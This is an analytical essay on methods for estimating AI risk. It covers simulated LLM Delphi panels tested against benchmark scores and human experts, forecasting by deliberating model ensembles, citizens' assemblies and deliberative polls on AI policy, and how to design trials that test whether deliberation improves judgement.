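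Asking experts for a direct estimate as well as using the risk model is the right plan, because the two methods fail in different ways. If the experts' direct estimate is $500 million and the risk model gives $50 million, somebody has either left out a factor or answered a different question, and the organiser can ask which happened. The direct question adds only one estimate to the 50 that each expert already makes.

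Breaking a harm into parts can also be useful when the estimate of the total is poor. The first full risk model of nuclear reactors, which American regulators published in 1975, drew so much criticism that they partly rejected it in 1979. But in that model, seemingly minor faults contributed more to the danger than the spectacular failures regulators had worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with such faults. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research centre GovAI, splits that risk into attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. The main bottleneck it identifies is finding rare software flaws that let a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. Defenders can use that finding without knowing the total risk.

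### How Scalable Delphi works

SaferAI's simulated panellists answered once and never saw each other's estimates. Scalable Delphi, the method of Lorenz and Fritz, has language models carry out the whole Delphi process:

1. A person writes the question and the background evidence.
2. Five copies of a model each receive a different role. For cyberattacks, these are a specialist in defending networks, an engineer who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, an analyst of criminal groups and a compliance officer.
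3. Each copy gives an estimate, a plausible range and a rationale without seeing the others' answers.
4. Another copy acts as mediator and writes the usual anonymous summary, without recommending a number.
5. The panellists revise their estimates.
6. The software combines the final answers. It uses the mean for most single estimates, the median where a few answers are very high, and an equally weighted mixture where panellists have given full ranges.

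No person takes part after the first step. If the question is badly worded, nobody can interrupt to ask what it means.

### Predicting test scores

The quantities in a risk model have no answer sheet, so Lorenz and Fritz first tried their panels on a related task that does. They took published results from three sets of hacking tests, hid the success rate of one AI agent (a language model with tools), and asked the panel to work it out from the other agents' results. The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1:

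| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true rates, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with the true rates, Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Average error, GPT-5.1 | 5.7 points | 4.5 points | 5.6 points |
| Average error, Opus 4.1 | 6.1 points | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Average error from guessing the mean of the other results | 12.3 points | 20.0 points | 16.7 points |
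| Correlation within one kind of task, with full information | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| The same, with agents and tests anonymous | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.40 |

(The last two rows are averages.)

These are good predictions, and memory doesn't seem to explain them. When the researchers asked the models for the Cybench results without giving them any other scores, the errors were about three to four times as large. The panels also did nearly as well on agents whose results appeared after the models' training data ended.

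Most of the accuracy disappears when the agents' names are hidden. The negative correlations look strange, but they have a simple explanation. Suppose a panel with no useful information guesses the average of the results it can see. If $S$ is the sum of all $n$ success rates and $q_i$ is the hidden one, the guess is

$$\hat{q}_i = \frac{S - q_i}{n-1}$$

Hiding a high result lowers the average of the remaining results, so a panel that guesses that average will guess lowest for the best agents. If it always guessed this way, the correlation between its guesses and the hidden results would be exactly −1. The anonymous panels were therefore doing little more than guessing from the average and from patterns in the numbers.

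The names help because the models already know a lot about other AI systems. One panellist reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than the latest Claude models but stronger than o3-mini, and chose a figure in between. A good estimator should use such knowledge, but a risk panel has no similar cases with known results on either side of the one it is estimating. On CyberGym, the panels made their largest errors when the hidden agent was better than all the others and they had to extrapolate beyond the results they had seen. Most questions about future AI also require this kind of extrapolation.

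The high overall correlation for BountyBench also reflects an easy-to-predict pattern, which is that most agents are far better at repairing a known flaw than at finding an unknown one. A rule that used only the average for each kind of task already reached a correlation of 0.79.

The tests also left out the mediator and second round that make the method a Delphi. Each panellist answered once, so the correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 are evidence about averaging five answers from a model, but not about what the simulated discussion adds.

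### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz next ran two rounds of their method on questions that human experts had already answered. In the malware workshop, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups were 16.6 points apart, and GPT-5.1's estimates were therefore far from the other group's. Nobody knows which group was right, so the result shows only that the simulated estimates were reasonable by human standards, not that they were accurate.

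The simulated panels also repeated a mistake that some experts had noticed. One Cybench task had taken the human teams about two hours, partly because it was tedious. Experts put the chance of successful malware at 30 to 39% for an AI that could solve the task. The simulated panels' estimates were 51 to 61%, perhaps because they treated the long solving time as a measure of difficulty.

On SaferAI's ransomware questions, the simulated panels again came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. These are the median estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest test tasks:

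| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (the product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

All else being equal, a risk model's estimate of harm would be about 19 times as high with Opus 4.1's counts as with GPT-5.1's. The rationales don't explain the difference. Both panels mentioned the same limits on the number of criminals, such as police action and a crowded market, but put the maximum at very different levels. SaferAI's own panel, which used another Claude model, had given lower counts than the experts. An organiser therefore can't correct for the error by assuming simulated panels always guess too low or too high.

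The third comparison was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level, which 22 specialists had estimated for a 2019 study. With strong warming, the simulated panels' estimates were about 65 millimetres by 2050, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two simulated medians differed by a factor of 2.6. In all three comparisons, the panels were closest to the experts on questions near known figures and furthest apart on those that required long extrapolation.

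### The ransom question

One disagreement turned out to have a simple cause. SaferAI's worksheet gave the 30% payment rate and the $550,000 average payment, and asked how the ransom would change with AI. The human experts started from $550,000, the amount a victim pays when there is a payment. In each simulated panel, four of the five panellists started from

$$0.30 \times \$550{,}000 = \$165{,}000$$

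which is the average over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim pays nothing.

Lorenz and Fritz treat $550,000 as the correct starting point because the study was meant to estimate the amount paid. But the wording was ambiguous because it referred to the average across all successful attacks, so $165,000 was an understandable reading. The mistake would still have mattered in the risk model. If a separate step multiplies the ransom by the 30% payment rate, starting from $165,000 applies that rate twice and reduces the average loss to $49,500.

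The simulated discussion made matters worse in the Opus 4.1 panel. Its first estimates for the least capable AI were $170,000, $170,000, $175,000, $180,000 and $575,000. The mediator reported the average, $254,000, and noted that one expert was much higher than the rest. That panellist, the only one with the intended reading, then cut its estimate to $275,000 because it was an outlier, which brought the panel closer to agreement but lost the right answer. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the panellist in the same position kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

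A better mediator would have asked each panellist which quantity it was estimating. The written rationales would not have revealed the mistake, because those from the Opus 4.1 panel mentioned only modest improvements in the criminals' methods. The multiplication appeared in the models' reasoning traces, the longer working text they produce before an answer, so an organiser who saves only the estimates and rationales could not find it.

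Lorenz and Fritz then specified that they wanted the amount paid when a victim pays. Every panellist's first estimate for the least capable AI moved to within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's median stayed within 6% of the human median at all five levels of AI ability. Opus 4.1's median rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level, but this came from an assumption that AI would help criminals extract more money, not from a misreading of the question.

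### Why agreement among copies means little

In an ordinary Delphi study, a narrow range of answers after two rounds might suggest that the experts have good reasons for their estimate. With a simulated panel, it may only show that the same model has answered five times. Lorenz and Fritz measured how far apart the answers to the ransomware questions were:

| | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
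| Different roles, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same role, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Changing the model made twice as much difference as changing the role, and mediation almost removed the differences between roles. Replacing the five cybersecurity roles with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average malware estimate by only 2 or 3 points. Two copies of GPT-5.1 have the same information whatever roles they are assigned, whereas a human compliance officer and malware engineer would normally know different things.

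The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose $k$ panellists make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have the correlation $\rho$. Their average is as accurate as the average of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent panellists. If the correlation is 0.8, five copies are worth about 1.2 independent panellists, and even a thousand copies are worth only 1.25. Two different models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.33, so adding one different model would help more than adding hundreds of copies. These correlations are only illustrations, and nobody can measure the real ones for estimates of catastrophe. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues' finding that leading models make highly correlated forecasts suggests that even a panel of different models is worth fewer independent forecasters than it has members.

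The panellists' stated ranges don't solve the problem either. In the tests with known answers, the true rate fell inside a panellist's range in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the test. The instructions did not say how often the ranges should contain the truth, so Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. But a risk model has to treat the ranges as a measure of uncertainty, and if they are too narrow, it will make extreme losses look rarer than the evidence suggests.

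Human panels converge too. On the ransomware questions, the spread of the human experts' estimates fell by about a quarter between the rounds, compared with about 60% in the Opus 4.1 panel and about a fifth in the GPT-5.1 panel, whose estimates started much closer together. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models as signs of uncertainty. Both are better than the final spread, though neither can reveal an error that all the models share.

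### When different models exchange forecasts

Researchers can test the accuracy of a simulated discussion directly by using questions whose answers later become known. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, took 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. Groups of three models made forecasts separately, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Some groups had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of the same model. In some groups all three received the same background information, and in others each received a different part of it.

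| Log loss of the group's median forecast (lower is better) | Before exchange | After exchange | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

(The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the exchange made no real difference.)

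Different models with the same information improved by 0.020, or about 4%. The geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened rose from about 60.6% to 61.8%. Copies of one model did not improve and may have become slightly worse, which fits SaferAI's experience that a second round did not noticeably improve its simulated panel's estimates.

The evidence for the improvement is fairly weak. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. A common correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the four tests met that threshold. But the two groups of different models improved by similar amounts, which makes a small real benefit more plausible.

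Using different models may have helped as much as letting the models talk. Before any exchange, the groups of different models had a lower log loss than the groups of copies, by 0.024 when all members had the same information and by 0.042 when they had different information. The study did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, an organiser can get at least half of the benefit without any discussion, by asking three companies' models the same question and taking the median.

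Schneider and Schramm had expected the exchange to help by pooling facts, as in a hidden-profile task. But the background information did not detectably improve even the first forecasts, so there may have been little worth pooling. The researchers speculate that the models may instead have gained by noticing errors in each other's reasoning, which copies of one model would be less likely to do if they all make the same errors.

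### Where a simulated panel is useful

Simulated panels are cheap. Repeating the malware workshop with GPT-5.1 cost Lorenz and Fritz $1.69 and took five minutes. Running the ransomware questions cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1, and all the runs they report cost about $530 in total. SaferAI's human panel took weeks or months of part-time work by people who are hard to recruit.

The best use of that speed is to test the questions before any expert sees them. An organiser could run a draft questionnaire through two or three different models and read the reasoning for cases where the panellists interpreted the same question differently. This would probably have caught the ransom problem in an afternoon, and might also have caught the gap between the "severe" and "catastrophic" levels of financial loss in the 272-expert study. The models' estimates don't need to be accurate for this.

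Repeating a panel also helps when someone disputes an assumption. The organiser can change one sentence and see which estimates move, whereas human experts would remember their first answers. An exact repeat is possible only while the same model remains available, which is a reason to use models that anyone can download. Two of these, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, predicted the test scores about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but they came out after the results were public, so their training data may have included some of the answers.

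A simulated panel can respond to new evidence within minutes, but it can also overreact, so its quick updates deserve more caution. Lorenz and Fritz gave their ice-sheet panel a few years of new measurements, which differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres for each ice sheet. The panel's median for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. They do not claim that a change of this size was justified, and it seems large for so little new evidence about the next three centuries.

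The strongest objection to replacing human experts entirely with simulated panels is that nobody has shown either to be accurate on these questions. Language models learn from the same reports that experts read, so the two may agree because they share sources, which may be wrong. Disagreement is more informative because it means that at least one panel is mistaken or that the two interpreted the question differently.

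An organiser can have two or three language models estimate every factor, run the risk model with each set of estimates, and see which factors change the total most. In the ransomware scenario, a 6% change in one step's chance of success changes the total by 6%, while replacing GPT-5.1's estimate of 27 criminal groups with Opus 4.1's estimate of 175 multiplies the total by 6.5. This suggests that if nine experts can spare only a day, they should spend it estimating the number of criminal groups.

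## Public deliberation on AI risk

A risk model might estimate that AI-assisted ransomware will cost small businesses $38 million a year. Whether that is too much, and whether the businesses or the AI developers should pay, are value judgements. Knowing how malware works gives experts no special right to make those judgements for everyone else.

### Questions for citizens

Suppose experts put the chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people at 2% over five years, and expect that delaying the most advanced systems by a year would halve that chance. The delay would then prevent 10,000 deaths on average (1% of a million). Suppose they also expect the delay to hold back medicines that would have saved 8,000 people.

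More research could improve all of these figures, but it wouldn't settle whether a small chance of one enormous disaster matters more than thousands of deaths from illness. It also wouldn't settle whether patients should bear the burden of protecting everyone, or whether the remaining 1% risk is low enough to accept.

Most people answering an ordinary poll on these questions would not have thought about them for long. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that polls give only broad indications of how people might judge different proposals. Assemblies and similar forums give participants time to hear the arguments before they answer.

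Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests a division of labour in which the public sets values and priorities and experts work out how to put them into practice. But priorities depend partly on facts. Someone who ranks disinformation above biological weapons may think disinformation is worse, or may only think it is more likely. The ranking alone doesn't show which they meant, and they could be wrong about the likelihood.

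The US National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommends a closer connection, in which expert analysis and public deliberation alternate and each informs the other. On AI risk, the process might go like this:

1. Citizens say which harms they care about and what they would count as serious.
2. Experts estimate how likely those harms are under different policies, and explain where they disagree.
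3. Citizens use the estimates to discuss what is tolerable, and ask for any analysis they find missing.
4. Experts answer, and citizens make their recommendations.

The 272-expert study could have included the first step. Its researchers decided to put a million deaths and $100 billion in losses at the same level of harm, and to leave harm to AI systems off the scale. Both decisions were value judgements that a citizens' panel could have made before the experts estimated anything.

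Alternating takes longer, and the experts keep considerable influence because they choose which policies to analyse. If nobody has estimated the effect of a two-year delay, citizens will find it hard to recommend one, though they can ask for an estimate in the third step.

### The 2023 exercise with OpenAI

*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early attempt to find out what the public wanted AI developers to worry about. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, recruited 1,000 people who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants used the pairwise voting tool All Our Ideas to rank statements about what they most wanted to ensure in making AI safe for the public.

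The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants added the other 44, including all of the top five. A score of 67 means, roughly, that a statement won two comparisons out of three:

| Statement (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI, since relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
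| Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful questions | 64 |
| AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
| AI is dangerous and needs regulation like that for nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI is as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| AI runs wild without regulations or disclaimers | 20 |

The organisers concluded that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West". The two lowest scores support this, but the third lowest went to the statement in favour of the strictest regulation. Voters seem to have wanted rules in general without accepting the comparison with nuclear weapons. The question also made a low score for deregulation likely, because it was about how to make AI safe.

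Another conclusion was that people worry about relying too much on AI. This rests heavily on the winning statement, which combined that worry with a wish for people to understand AI, so a voter who wanted only the understanding would have chosen it too. When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, "Understanding" came second, while "Cognitive Impact", which covers effects on critical thinking, came twelfth.

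"Advanced AI", the category for systems that take over or develop survival instincts, came sixth overall and third among the 11 categories that describe a kind of risk. Misuse ranked higher, but that category combined biological weapons with scams and disinformation, so the ranking doesn't show how the public weighs catastrophes against everyday harms.

It also can't show how many people would prefer to stop developing AI. The moderators removed statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. This made sense because the organisers wanted ideas for testing language models, but in a process about how much risk to accept, it would remove one of the main answers before anyone could vote on it.

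Six participants then met OpenAI staff at a roundtable. One, who used ChatGPT daily, feared that AI would weaken critical thinking, just as satellite navigation has left people less able to remember routes. Another worried that governments would come to rely on AI for decisions because it led to better ones, and that people would lose control over their lives. The six had volunteered, and the organisers had checked that they were seriously interested, so they can't represent the other 994 participants.

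OpenAI had agreed beforehand to attend the meeting and respond to the findings. It also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. In its response, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed work it was already doing, such as its grants to ten teams experimenting with public input. It promised to support research in line with the recommendations but did not name any decision it had changed because of them.

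The exercise measured priorities only once, so it could not show whether participants changed their minds, and most of them never discussed anything with each other. *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, a more recent survey by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, has the same limits. More than 1,000 Americans cast 87,317 votes using a new version of Polis, the opinion-clustering tool. The average person voted on 77 of about 1,150 statements, or around 7%.

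### Forums with before-and-after surveys

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs deliberative polls, which measure how participants' views change. A representative sample answers a survey, reads briefing material, talks in small groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. *Science and Technology*, from the lab's parent centre, CDDRL, describes a poll on generative AI that the lab ran with Meta in 2023, in which 1,545 people took part in video discussions with an AI moderator.

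The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held another deliberation in October 2024, on how AI agents that do tasks such as booking a trip should treat their users. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers an October 2025 poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as hiring, healthcare and housing. The lab also describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, in *People Shaping AI*. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on a year of larger international consultations.

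| | Participants | Comparison group | AI tool | Change in knowledge or opinion | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exercise, 2023 | 1,000 in the US | None | None in the voting | Not measured | AI safety in general, including severe risks |
| Meta forum, 2024 | About 900 in five countries | 1,033 | Not specified | Some gains in knowledge, and more positive views of AI in several countries | Product rules |
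| Colorado law, 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 | Not specified | Measured, but not in the lab's summary | Legal rules for algorithms |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 in the US and India | Not in the summaries | AI-assisted discussion platform | Not in the summaries | Product rules |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 6,000 in 70 countries, over seven rounds | None reported | AI-enabled interface that also asks for reasons | None reported from the discussions themselves | Trust and everyday use |

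None of them was mainly about severe risk. The Global Dialogues have since moved on to the economy. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the eighth, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries considered how to share the wealth that AI creates. That question doesn't cover how much danger people would accept.

The industry-wide forum came closest to addressing how much risk is tolerable. Participants liked AI agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to agents in those fields if the user had to approve each action before it was final. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) also reports that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

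Requiring the user's approval works when the person who approves the action also bears the risk. It doesn't work when an AI helps someone make a biological weapon, because that user would approve every step and the victims would have no say. Organisers therefore can't infer the public's tolerance for catastrophic risk from its views on product settings.

### What the forums changed

The 2024 Meta forum provides the most detail. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards but still found technical ones difficult, such as hallucination, the tendency of AI systems to produce false statements. People need to understand hallucination to decide how far to trust an AI system.

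Participants also became less likely to agree that people will feel less lonely with AI or that more proactive agents are intrusive. They became more likely to agree that agents save companies a lot of time and that AI makes people more creative. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

Several of these opinions are partly factual. For example, researchers can study whether AI agents save companies time, and could compare participants' answers with the evidence. CDDRL's summary describes how opinions changed but not whether they became more accurate. Because Meta develops AI and helped run the forum, a shift towards more positive views deserves more scrutiny than if an independent organisation had run it alone, but the shift is not evidence that anyone slanted the material.

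The comparison group took both surveys without deliberating. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) says its main purpose was to show that changes resulted from the event. The effect of the forum is the change among participants minus the change in the comparison group:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

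CDDRL's summary gives no figure for the use of AI in the Turkish comparison group. If that group's use had risen from 70% to 75% over the same weeks, 9 of the 14 points would be due to the forum.

A small comparison group makes the estimated effect of deliberation less precise. If about half of each group supports a proposal at the end, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 9 percentage points between the two national groups and up to 18 points between the two Colorado groups. Tracking how each person's answers changed would narrow these margins, but the Colorado sample would probably still be too small to detect a moderate effect.

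Dropout can also distort the result. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a deliberative poll with 570 people in two groups, 271 of whom completed the final survey. If people who disliked the discussion were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would make the discussion look more persuasive than it was.

Even a perfect comparison would measure only the combined effect of the whole event. Participants read a briefing, heard experts and talked to each other, and any of these could have changed their minds. To isolate the effect of the discussion, the organisers would need a third group that only read the briefing. To isolate the effect of an AI moderator, they would need some discussion groups with a human moderator or no moderator.

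In an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, also listed by CDDRL, participants became more supportive of AI in the public sector after learning more about its proposed uses. Participants in the Meta forum also viewed AI more favourably after learning more about it. There is little reason to expect the same from briefings on severe risks, which would describe weapons and loss of control instead of useful services.

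The Global Dialogues suggest a reason to be careful with AI tools in such forums. In the 2025 index, 58% of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. After talking to an AI, 44.5% felt more certain of their beliefs and only 4.8% felt less certain. These are self-reports about everyday use, so they may not apply to a moderated discussion. Still, organisers want participants to question a summary and reconsider their views, and many may arrive with habits that make them less likely to do either.

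### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Some people want assemblies to do much more than advise companies on their products. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue for a citizens' assembly that would help slow the development of the most powerful AI systems. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments.

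In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that AI development needed pacing. Landemore and Tang doubt that agreement among company heads is enough, because companies fear their rivals and the United States and China fear each other. Each company can also say that if it slows down, China wins.

Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt. In this game, hunters who work together catch a stag, but a hunter who loses faith in the others leaves to catch a hare. Some invented payoffs show how it works for a company deciding whether to slow down:

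| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 6 | 4 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability $p$, slowing down is worth $10p$ on average and racing is worth $6p + 4(1-p)$. Slowing down is the better choice when $p$ is above 50%, so nobody has to force a company that is confident enough in its rival. That confidence is harder to reach with more companies. If six companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping their promise to slow down, all six will keep it only about 53% of the time.

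Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and governments need a way to verify each other's behaviour and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so the evaluators' reports won't reassure a rival government.

Whether the game is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous the race is. If racing while the rival slows down is worth 12 instead of 6, racing is better whatever the rival does, and no witness can help. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and a government might see it that way if it expected leading to bring a decisive advantage and little danger. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, one side put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. If two governments differed this much, one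 could see a stag hunt and the other a prisoner's dilemma.

A government might also reply that inspectors would make better witnesses than people chosen by lot. Inspectors can read training records, and each side can appoint its own. This is a good objection to using an assembly for verification, but a much weaker one to letting an assembly choose the limits that the inspectors check. Washington and Beijing would each distrust limits from the other, so a body that neither side selected might have a real advantage, if both allowed their citizens to take part freely.

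Such an assembly would still depend on disputed estimates. Its organisers should present the 20% and the 0.12% separately, with the reasons for each, and ask members what they would recommend if each were right. Governments should know which recommendations, if any, hold under both figures and which hold under only one.

Tang's record in Taiwan is part of the case for public participation. Rose cites Tang's finding that trust in government there rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, after reforms that combined digital tools with changes in values and communication. Those years also included a change of government and the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, which Taiwan handled well, so it is hard to say how much the reforms contributed. In a stag hunt, though, trust has some value even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate, because distrust causes the hunt to fail.

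A few local assemblies on severe risk could come before a global one, and would show whether members can use conflicting expert estimates. Rose mentions an assembly on AI in Snohomish and a set of panels in Utah. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to feed into international talks on AI. In September 2026 it was still designing a toolkit for the community assemblies.

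### Language models in democratic decisions

A global assembly would probably need AI to translate and to handle thousands of contributions. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They judge several uses of the models by the values democracy serves, such as equal standing, control over those in power, political participation, and better decisions.

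They are most open to using models for summaries, provided these are accurate. They worry that models report common points well but miss rare ones, such as a brilliant idea or a warning from a few people whom a policy would harm. A summary of doubtful accuracy also gives the losing side a reason to reject the result. They hold models to a higher standard than people, because people can be held accountable for their errors and different people's biases tend to cancel out.

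That last argument is weaker for a single assembly. It may have only one team of human summarisers, with no other team's biases to offset theirs, and the organiser can take responsibility for a model's errors just as it can for an employee's. The evidence about minority views supports Lazar and Manuali more strongly, because summaries from newer models still seem to represent unusual opinions somewhat less well.

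Lazar and Manuali object more to models that combine people's views into a new statement, as the Habermas Machine does. The statement may win approval because it is too vague to disagree with. People who lose an ordinary vote can see how the rule produced the result, but they can't inspect or reliably repeat a language model's steps, and somebody may have manipulated the model with hidden instructions. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics is short of proposals.

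Defenders of these tools can answer that the model only writes a draft. If members can amend the draft and then accept or reject it by majority vote, the decision rests on a vote that everyone can count. Parliaments already pass laws that officials have drafted. Such a vote meets the objection about opaque decisions, but whoever writes the draft still influences which options reach it. The moderators of the 2023 exercise had the same influence when they removed the call to stop developing AI. Publishing every rejected option, and letting a modest number of members restore one, would limit this influence in both cases.

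Lazar and Manuali's argument is strongest against AI representatives that vote or argue on people's behalf. They accept that such a representative might follow its user's preferences more faithfully than many politicians do. But the users would lose the chance to change their minds by meeting people who disagree, and the representatives' opinions might be too similar. The similar opinions on HABERMOLT, the platform for AI representatives, give some support to the second worry.

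They regard AI facilitators as mostly harmless, though they suspect that people compromise more readily face to face. They point out that the experiments they reviewed were calm and had little at stake, and that almost any method would look good in those conditions. This is a fair criticism of forums on chatbot rules. A decision to slow AI development would affect jobs, profits and national power, and participants would face far more pressure.

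Lazar and Manuali's survey of projects dates from mid-2024, and models have since improved at reading long texts, but the arguments about participation and opacity don't depend on how capable the models are. They see a larger role for AI outside formal decisions, helping citizens find and discuss information, and they expect models could extract what the public thinks much more effectively once researchers agree on what makes a good summary. An organiser could accept nearly all of their case and still use AI to translate briefings and sort comments for an assembly whose members write and vote on the recommendations.

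### Signs of better judgement

Participants in the 2024 Meta forum rated it highly and felt it had shown them other perspectives. People can enjoy a discussion that leaves them misinformed, so organisers need other evidence of whether it improved their judgement.

Researchers can test whether deliberation makes factual beliefs more accurate by asking participants questions with known answers before and after it, and putting the same questions to a comparison group that does not deliberate. A company might ask about the benefits of AI, while a campaign group might ask about accidents, so each side should write half of the test.

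Value judgements can't be checked against a known right answer, but some combinations of them are mistakes. Suppose a participant accepts a 1% chance of a million deaths but rejects a 0.1% chance of 10,000 deaths, when the cause, victims and benefits are the same. The rejected risk is both less likely and less deadly. If such mistakes became rarer among participants than in the comparison group, the discussion would have made people's judgements more coherent.

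Organisers can also check whether members use the expert analysis. They could ask some small groups to imagine that a one-year delay halves the risk of catastrophe, and others that it cuts the risk by a tenth. Support for the delay should be lower in the second set. If support is the same in both sets, the experts' estimates probably had little influence. The order in which the experts speak should not affect support.

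A second assembly, with new members and a briefing by different authors, would show how much the recommendations depend on who attended and what they read. If one assembly accepts a 1% risk and the other refuses anything above 0.01%, neither figure should count as the public's considered view. Close agreement would be more encouraging, though both assemblies could have relied on the same mistaken experts.

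## Testing whether the process improved judgement

In March 2026, people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of advanced AI, answered the same survey before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 60% of attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. After the event, the median estimate among the 89 people who answered both times was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment.

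The survey does not establish whether the change was learning, as someone who already thinks the risk is high might say, or persuasion, as a sceptic might say. To find out, a researcher needs questions whose answers can be checked and a comparison that shows what caused the change.

### A trial with four conditions

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether an AI mediator makes a panel more accurate. The organiser collects questions about AI that will resolve within a year and assigns people at random to groups of five. Everyone records a private estimate, spends the same amount of time on the question, and records a final estimate. Only the middle step differs. The scores here are invented:

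| Condition | Between the first and final estimates | Log loss of the median |
|---|---|---|
| People working separately | Each person studies the evidence alone | 0.50 |
| Discussion without AI | The group talks, and a person writes the summary | 0.48 |
| Discussion with AI | The group talks, and a language model writes the summary | 0.46 |
| AI alone | The model studies the same evidence, without any people | 0.45 |

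Discussion lowers the log loss by 0.02, and the AI summary lowers it by another 0.02. An organiser who ran only the first and third conditions might credit the AI with the whole 0.04. The last row shows that the organiser could have had a slightly better forecast without recruiting anybody.

The people working separately have to spend as long on the evidence as the groups spend talking. Otherwise the discussion may seem to improve judgement only because it made people think for longer. A model has no real equivalent of an hour's thought, so the organiser should fix the prompt and the number of runs in advance and take the median result. Trying 20 prompts and reporting the best result would give the AI an unfair advantage.

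Everyone should also get the same folder of evidence, frozen on the same day, and either all or none of the conditions should include web search. A model that found a prediction market's price could copy it, as AI systems could on ForecastBench. The questions must still be unresolved when the trial runs, so that no model has had access to the answer.

Each question should go to one group in every condition, so that no condition gets easier questions than the others. If there is money for a fifth condition, people in it should each work alone with the AI. That would show whether talking to each other still helps once everyone has a model to consult.

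### How many questions the trial needs

Let $\delta$ be the true gain in log loss, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the two sets of scores. The number of questions needed is

$$n = \left(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}\right)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

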